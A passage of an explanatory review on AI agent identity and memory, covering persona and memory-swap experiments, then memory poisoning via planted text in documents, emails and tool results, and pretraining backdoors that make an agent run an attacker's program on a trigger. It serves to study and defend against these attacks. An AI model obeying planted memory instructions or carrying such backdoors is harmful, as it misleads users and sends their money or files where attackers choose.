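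A more telling test swapped the memories and histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their persona prompts in place. With Leonard's memories and history, Jacquelynn's copy sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 without them, and 37% of these 1,148 messages went to Leonard's old contacts. Leonard's closest contact, Mary, stopped writing to the agent with Leonard's persona and began writing to the one with Leonard's memories. No one had told Mary about the swap, so Mary seems to have responded to how the two agents now behaved.

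The table below shows what changed after the swap, averaged over a handful of agents. A score of 0 means an agent behaved as it would have without the swap, 1 means it behaved like the donor, and a negative score means it became less like the donor.

| Behaviour | Swapped memories and history (4 agents) | Swapped persona (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
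| What it wrote to itself before acting | 0.59 | −0.90 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In the running world, a new persona prompt changed how much an agent did but barely changed its traits, while in the separate personality tests it moved the agent about halfway toward the new persona. The agents in the running world also had a long conversation history in view, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues' work on goal drift suggests that models continue patterns they find in such a history. The contrast rests on only two persona swaps, both from the same pair of agents, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

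### How both results can hold

Fraile Navarro found that an agent can lose its persona even when its history is preserved. Alisch and colleagues found that memories can change an agent's character without any loss of the persona prompt. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different kinds of identity. Fraile Navarro mainly asked who was speaking, while Alisch and colleagues scored traits and conduct. An agent could keep answering to its own name while behaving more like the donor of its memories.

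The experiments also changed different things. Every agent in the simulated world had some kind of persona prompt, so the swaps show what happens when a persona and a set of memories conflict. Paul's software removed the persona prompt and left only the software's own instructions. An agent may end up somewhere between two characters when both are in its context window, and revert to the default assistant when nothing recent gives it a character to play.

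The content of the memories also matters. A heartbeat and its reply contain almost no information about who Paul is. The agents in the simulated world chose what to remember and put it in their own words, so their notes expressed the persona as well as recording events. In a hypothetical case where nobody replies to an agent's post, an authoritarian agent might note that people here lack discipline, while a shy one might note that it must have said something wrong. Whoever receives the first note gets an opinion along with the event. Fraile Navarro's result agrees with that of Alisch and colleagues here, because the only kind of history that preserved Paul was a conversation full of Paul's character.

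The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much experience alone shapes an agent. An experimenter could separate the effect of events from that of the note-writer's attitude by having an authoritarian persona and a shy one write notes on the same transcript, then giving each set of notes to separate copies of a third agent. If the two groups of copies came to differ, the cause would be the writer's attitude, since the events were identical. To measure the effect of events, the experimenter would keep the same writer and vary the transcript.

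The transplants changed the agents' manner as well as their accounts of the past. This counts against a prediction of the view that logs are an agent's episodic memory, namely that a different log would change only the account. A defender of that view can reply that the agent selected and worded the notes, so they are closer to extracted facts than to a log. That reply works for the personality tests, where only the notes moved, but less well for the running world, where the word-for-word conversation history moved with them. Neither experiment changed the weights, so both compare one kind of text with another.

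### Adding memories to a persona

In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found little sign that an agent's own memories keep its character stable, even if memories from a different persona can change it. They built six agents, three playing older adults and three playing health workers, and ran each one five times through ten scenarios, such as a family conflict or a recent bereavement. They scored every reply on five personality traits.

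Their main measure was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether several items measure the same trait:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of agents' scores on item $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Suppose two items measure anxiety, and one agent scores 5 on both while another scores 1 on both. Each item has a variance of 4, the totals of 10 and 2 have a variance of 16, and $\alpha$ is $2 \times (1 - 8/16) = 1$. If both agents instead score 3 on the second item, its variance is 0, the totals of 8 and 4 have a variance of 4, and $\alpha$ falls to 0 because the second item no longer distinguishes the agents.

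| What the agent had | Alpha | Agreement between repeated tests | Roles told apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona description | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3 |
| Memory as well | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9 |
| A map of its beliefs as well | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuning as well | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2 |

Memory raised alpha by 0.004, which is indistinguishable from chance. It may have made the agents slightly easier to tell apart, perhaps because they had different pasts to talk about. The large gain came from the map of beliefs, which is borrowed from cognitive behavioural therapy. The map connects an agent's history to general beliefs, such as "If I ask for help, people will reject me", and those beliefs to its thoughts and reactions in a given situation.

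This resembles the pattern in amnesia, where general knowledge of one's character does more than memories of particular events to preserve a sense of that character. But the map also gives the model fairly direct instructions on how to react, so a gain in consistency is unsurprising. All four conditions included the persona description, so the experiment shows only what memory adds to a persona. In the comparison with fine-tuning, training on records of older people's lives may have helped, but the models also differed in size. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, while their default model had 14 billion parameters.

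These results and the transplants suggest that memories affect an agent's character mostly when they conflict with its persona. Memories that an agent wrote under the same persona tend to repeat what is already in the prompt.

### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

Some designs let an agent edit its own self-description. This would let the agent keep it up to date, as K.C. did, but one bad reflection can then alter every later session. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built to record such edits. Twenty-five agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert where they die if they run out of water. Each has an original profile that nobody can change and a current profile that starts as a copy. Both list the agent's values, goals, personality and moral boundaries. The agent rates each new memory for importance. When the ratings reach a set total,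 the software shows the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and gives it the option to revise the current profile.

The agents seldom changed their profiles. In runs of 40 time steps, 5 of 25 agents did so with a reflection threshold of 40, 2 with a threshold of 80, and 1 with a threshold of 150. A higher threshold gives an agent fewer chances to reflect, so the designer's choice of threshold largely determines how often an agent's identity changes.

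In a separate pilot of nine longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which were promises not to deceive themselves. An agent named Seraveth wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, whose assigned persona was ruthless, promised not to use spiritual language to hide a will to power. Ng and colleagues advise against interpreting these promises as self-knowledge. Asking a model to compare an old profile with a new one may lead it to write a story about moral growth, and the wording may come from training to be helpful and harmless. They have not yet run the same simulation with agents that have no persona, which would help separate these causes.

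The simulation also doesn't enforce the boundaries, and the measure counts profile edits, not changes in conduct. One agent, Hale, revised its identity five times in one run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception", but never completed a trade. In the Paul experiment, conduct was normal although identity had changed. An edited profile may be the reverse, with a new description but the same conduct.

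If the original profile is stored where the agent cannot edit it, a developer can compare it with the edited version and restore the original. With only one editable profile, the developer can do this only if the software saves old versions.

### Spreading identity over several stores

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026; not the Menon of the goal-drift experiments) proposes a remedy based on a case of amnesia. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient, Jimmie G., who could form no new memories but still responded to music, took part in religious services and used skills he had learned. Menon infers that human identity rests on several "anchors", so a person can lose one and keep the rest. Menon argues that current agents keep everything in a single memory store, so they lose their identity if they lose that store.

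The proposed software, soul.py, would spread identity over six files. One describes the agent's personality and values, and another logs its conversations. The others would hold working procedures, notes on what matters most, relationships with users, and a short list of traits against which the agent can check itself. Only the first two exist so far. Menon says that an agent has resilience of degree $k$ if its identity survives the loss of any $k-1$ anchors, and gives a lower limit for what remains after losing anchor $j$:

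$$I_{\text{remaining}} \ge 1 - w_j - \sum_{i \ne j}\delta_i$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of identity that the lost anchor carried, and $\delta_i$ is how much that loss weakens anchor $i$. If a persona file carried 0.6 of an agent's identity and losing it weakened the log's contribution by 0.3, at least 0.1 would remain. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. Menon has not tested the effect of removing one file at a time.

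The Paul study comes close to that test. Menon claims that the two existing files already give resilience of degree 2, because an agent that loses its persona file could rebuild itself from its memories. In the Paul study, the agent lost its persona prompt but kept the whole conversation. It carried on as Paul when the loss followed a conversation rich in Paul's character, but not when it followed a single heartbeat. So the log worked as a backup only when its latest contents happened to describe the persona.

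Separate files can also fail together if the same software loads them. Paul's persona, heartbeat instructions and information about Discord all disappeared at once because one command supplied all three. The first version of soul.py puts both of its files into the system prompt, so a fault like Paul's could remove both. Jimmie G.'s surviving skills didn't need to be loaded by a program. The closest equivalent in an agent is its weights, which soul.py does not change. They hold the character of the default assistant, so an agent that loses its files still has a stable character, but not that of its persona.

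The formula also assumes that anchors contribute independently, which Menon calls an idealisation. The transplants give a reason to doubt this assumption, since the memories an agent writes for itself carry much of its persona. That overlap could help an agent recover a lost persona, but it also means that an agent that behaves out of character for a week may write memories that reinforce that behaviour.

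Regular identity checks look more promising, because Paul's change didn't show in ordinary conversation but a direct question revealed it every time. But a check works only if the wrong character would fail it. Menon's example lists honesty, helpfulness and curiosity as core values, with a concise, technical and warm style. The default Claude would probably pass that check, even though it revealed itself as soon as Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking.

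## How easily each store can be used to manipulate the agent

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. For example, if somebody gives an agent a false account number, it may later send money to the wrong person. An identity check can reveal that an agent has lost its persona, but it would not detect the false number, because the agent may keep its name and manner. An attacker can also target the weights by planting documents that a developer will later use for training.

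### Who can write to each store

An attacker can usually plant text in an agent's memory without direct access to the store. Agents read web pages, emails and shared documents, and their software records much of what they read, so anyone who can email the user may be able to put text in the log. Planting an extracted fact is a little harder, because a model first has to select the text as worth keeping. Planted text in either store normally affects only one user.

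To manipulate the weights, an attacker has to get text into a developer's training data, much of which comes from the public web. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites an estimate that an adversary could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and calculates that the tampered text could make up as much as 0.27% of a training set. The attacker then has to wait for the next model to be trained, but whatever that model learns from the text affects everyone who uses it.

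Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which an agent comes to save something:

1. The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember it.
2. The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent judges that the text qualifies.
3. The software condenses a conversation, and the text survives in the summary.
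4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

In the first channel, the instruction determines what the agent stores, while in the other three a model selects it. An outsider can influence all four through text the agent reads while working.

### Three stages that all have to succeed

A planted item does harm only if the agent writes it to memory, the software retrieves it in a later session, and the model then uses it as the attacker intended. The chance of all three is

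$$P(\text{harm}) = P(W)\times P(R \mid W)\times P(U \mid W, R)$$

where $W$ is writing, $R$ is retrieval and $U$ is use. Each later rate counts only the cases that got through the earlier stages, so the rates have to be multiplied. Any one of them alone can make an attack look far more successful than it is.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three stages for what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A user asks an assistant about a document in which an attacker has hidden an attempt to plant a false statement about that user. Later the user starts a new session, without the document. Some of the statements were meant to change the assistant's side of a conversation, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand. Others were meant to change what an agent did with its tools, such as where it sent files. The table shows how often each model saved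 the statement when it managed its own memory, in percent:

| Model | Statements aimed at conversation | Statements aimed at tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false statements much better than the other models, but mainly when the statements concerned tool use. The surrounding software explains some of the differences between models. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false statements when the researchers presented documents and memory the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. Claude stayed fairly resistant to false statements about tool use even in more permissive set-ups, so its training probably helps too.

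Having a separate model save memories reduced the problem but didn't solve it. That model saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but never the document. It still saved between 54% and 86% of the statements aimed at conversation, except when the assistant was Claude, when it saved 13.6%.

Suppose 100 people give Gemini 3.1 Pro a poisoned document, and each later asks about a related subject. At the rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for statements aimed at conversation, the assistant saves the false statement for 92 of them. The software retrieves it for 96.7% of those, which leaves 89 people, and the model uses it for 83.1% of those, which leaves 74:

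$$0.92 \times 0.967 \times 0.831 = 0.739$$

GPT-5.5 saved every statement in the same test, but only 58% of attacks on it succeeded from start to finish because it often did not use the memory. Across the five models with complete figures, the overall rate ranged from 41.0% for GPT-5.4 to 73.9% for Gemini. For statements aimed at tool use, the rate was between 60% and 66% for four models and 3% for Claude. Claude saved 3 false statements in 100 attempts and acted on all 3, so its rate of use was 100%, the highest of the five, although it was by far the safest model overall.

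The paper's introduction describes the 60–89% figure as the rate of retrieval, but its abstract describes it as the rate at which agents acted on a retrieved statement. The detailed results match the abstract, since retrieval succeeded 94% to 98% of the time in tasks related to the planted statement.

These figures apply only when the user later asks about something related. With unrelated requests, the overall success rate fell to between 0% and 1% for conversation and between 0% and 5% for tool use, largely because a model selected which memories were relevant. A plain similarity search always returns a fixed number of entries, and retrieved statements about tool use in at least 98% of unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that using such a search would raise the overall success rate in these tasks to as much as 27.5%.

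They also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites, where ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false statement in 24 of 25 attempts. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the test confirms that real products have this weakness but can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

### The same attack on five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared memory systems using the same tasks and the same attacker's aims. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna worked through a series of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat, with a new session for each task. One tool result in the first session contained a planted instruction. The researchers also tested versions of the instruction that they had strengthened for each system. All figures are percentages:

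| System | What it mainly stores | Wrote the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Acted on it in later tasks | Acted on the strengthened version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | Facts linked to their source episodes | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | Pinned notes, conversations and an archive | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
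| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | Episodes, and relations drawn from them | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the system had written nothing, so multiplying it by the writing rate would count failures to write twice. With A-MEM, for example, the instruction was retrieved in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks ($0.898 \times 0.234 = 0.210$).

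Memora's result shows that linking each extracted fact to its source, which lets an agent check the fact, can also give a poisoned episode a second way into the context window. In one run, a search returned 12 harmless facts, and the software followed their links to 7 earlier episodes. One of those episodes, which the search itself had not returned, contained the planted instruction. A more cautious design might keep the links but open an episode only when the agent has a reason to check a fact, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

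Graphiti did the reverse, keeping whole sessions but returning only short statements about how people and things were related. In one banking run, the stored episode contained the instruction word for word, but the returned statements left it out. Such condensing can also remove a hedge or a date that the agent needs. Graphiti was the least affected system with all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. Mem0's fact extraction gave less reliable protection. It stored the strengthened instruction 77% of the time with GPT-5.6-Luna but over 90% of the time with the DeepSeek and GLM models.

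These comparisons are between complete products that also differ in how much text they return, so they can't show that facts are generally safer than episodes.

The effect of a single planted instruction could last for dozens of sessions. In longer series of up to 60 tasks that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect weakened over time in four of the systems. Letta's agent kept acting on the instruction in about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta's pinned notes are always in the agent's context. The systems ranked differently when the agent began with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory. Letta's agent never acted on the instruction in that case, while Memora's did in 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of Memora's runs included at least one such action.

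### Events, facts and procedures

Dash and colleagues planted different kinds of content in the same agents. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases for two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. They report how often each program stored the content, and how often stored content then changed the agent's behaviour in a new session. Multiplying the two gives an overall rate, in percent:

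| Planted content | Channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | Explicit instruction | 8.1 | 36.8 |
| Instruction that depends on a condition | Explicit instruction | 9.4 | 70.5 |
| Claim that survives condensing | Condensation | 5.1 | 59.5 |
| False fact | Agent's own judgement | 0.5 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past success | Agent's own judgement | 3.7 | 26.0 |
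| Harmful procedure | Reusable procedure | Not available | 36.0 |

In Hermes, false facts and false events worked about equally well for manipulating the agent, and harmful procedures worked somewhat better than either. In OpenClaw, false events worked better than false facts, mostly because the agent saved 31.7% of the events but only 8.3% of the facts. Dash and colleagues consider procedures especially dangerous because they specify the steps an agent should take and Hermes can build on them each time it uses them. The benchmark measured behaviour in one later session, so it didn't test whether a harmful procedure becomes more entrenched with use.

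The choice of agent program made far more difference than the kind of content. Hermes saved more than OpenClaw and was also more likely to act on what it had saved (64.7% on average, against 17.4%). Hermes loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. This is good evidence that how a memory reaches the model matters more than what kind of memory it is. It doesn't isolate the effect of position in the prompt, however, because Hermes's memories are also always in context.

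One experiment suggests that agents may rely less on records of past events than on stored facts. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of agent, each with four models. The agents saved the content about 98% of the time, and acted on it after retrieval about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which stores earlier attempts at tasks as examples to learn from, was the least affected, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats a memory as an example rather than an established fact. But ExpeL was also the most easily misled by ordinary hidden instructions in its current input, which it followed 92% of the time, so storing examples did not make it resistant to manipulation in general.

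### Planting content in the weights

Attacks on training usually aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on normal text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

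The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, and a developer can't rely on a bigger training set to dilute the poison. The same pattern held during fine-tuning.

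But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that issue computer commands. The trigger was meant to make a poisoned agent download and run the attacker's program.

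The largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, showed the backdoored behavior for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. The rate for the file path was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

The 92.7% can't be compared directly with the rates for poisoned logs. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, the total would come out about the same:

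$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

This measure suits an attacker who can wait for one success among many users, but it exaggerates the risk in any single session.

The number of documents needed also seems to depend on the behaviour. A poisoning rate of 0.1% here meant roughly 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, success fell to 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 is not a reliable estimate of the number of documents needed to hijack an agent. But success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and the biggest commercial models are far larger than any of these.

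Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the rule as if it were a fact produced the 92.7%, while example conversations in which an assistant followed the rule produced 3.2%. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a belief intact. So the kind of content may matter more in the weights than in a log, at least for these two ways of presenting a rule.

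### Finding and removing a planted item

| Store | How someone could find it | What removing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Reading the entries and their sources | Deleting the entry and anything derived from it |
| Extracted facts | Reviewing the list | Deleting the fact and its source, so that the system doesn't extract it again |
| Trained weights | Finding the trigger, or searching the training data | Further training, with no guarantee, or starting again without the documents |

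An agent can copy a planted instruction into new entries when it records its later work. In MemoryDojo, when a planted instruction came back in a later task, the retrieved entries included at least one such copy in 18% to 40% of cases, depending on the memory system. With the strengthened instructions, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original would leave these copies in place, which counts against the prediction that a planted falsehood misleads an agent only until someone deletes the entry. That prediction was based on the view that logs are episodic memory.

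Extracted facts are short enough for a user to review, but a sentence such as "The user prefers this supplier" looks the same whoever it came from. People with source amnesia can have a similar problem. If they found out that someone had been inventing things, they often couldn't discount that person's statements, because they wouldn't remember which ones those were. Schacter and colleagues measured what such patients recalled, not what they believed, so their experiment doesn't show that amnesia makes people more gullible.

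Poisoned weights are the hardest to detect. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned ones. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses. Ordinary testing would therefore almost certainly miss the backdoor.

The evidence is mixed on whether clean training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave another model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further clean training slowly weakened it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) calls clean fine-tuning a lightweight remedy but notes that persistent poisoning can survive it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting text as a defence against poisoned training data.

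### Defences and what they cost

Defences for stored memory can work when the agent reads a document, when it saves something, or when the software retrieves an entry. The table compares four that researchers have tested:

| Defence | Result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions not to save anything on a document's say-so (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Claude and Gemini saved no false statements; Kimi saved 6.2%, or 64.6% when the attacker adapted | Tested models still saved what users directly asked them to |
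| Strict rules for saving, plus a check at retrieval (Torres and colleagues) | Average attack success below 12% with three models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B | A-MEM's answers scored about 0.01 to 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| PromptArmor, a filter that uses a large model (Dash and colleagues) | Caught 67.7% of attacks | False alarms on 1.0% of harmless inputs |
| DataFilter, a filter that uses a smaller model (Dash and colleagues) | Caught 23.0% of attacks | False alarms on 53.3% of harmless inputs |

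The figures for Claude, Gemini and Kimi are for statements aimed at conversation. The instructions added little overhead and worked very well with some models, but an adaptive attacker made them much less effective with Kimi. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about their defence, so their 12% may be too optimistic. The defence also needs a capable model to apply the rules. Without the check at retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B let through 77% of the poisoned memories under the strictest rules, compared with about 15% for the other three models.

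A more basic limitation of filters built to catch hidden instructions is that they cannot check whether a statement is true if they see only the text. A false statement about a company's policy, for example, may look exactly like a true one. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of an instruction, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

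The choice of memory system can also help protect the agent. Graphiti and Mem0, the two systems least affected by the basic instruction in MemoryDojo, also completed the most tasks, at 80% and 77%. But they recalled less from long histories. When Yang and colleagues asked questions about earlier conversations, Graphiti answered 70% correctly and Mem0 64%, compared with 77% for A-MEM and 75% for Memora. The agents had been exposed to the planted instructions by then, so these scores don't measure how much each design alone reduces recall.

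Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by running commands in isolation or asking a person to confirm a risky one. This works whichever store holds the false content, since an agent misled into sending money to the wrong account still has to request the transfer. It would not catch an assistant that recommends a brand because its memory contains a preference the user never expressed.
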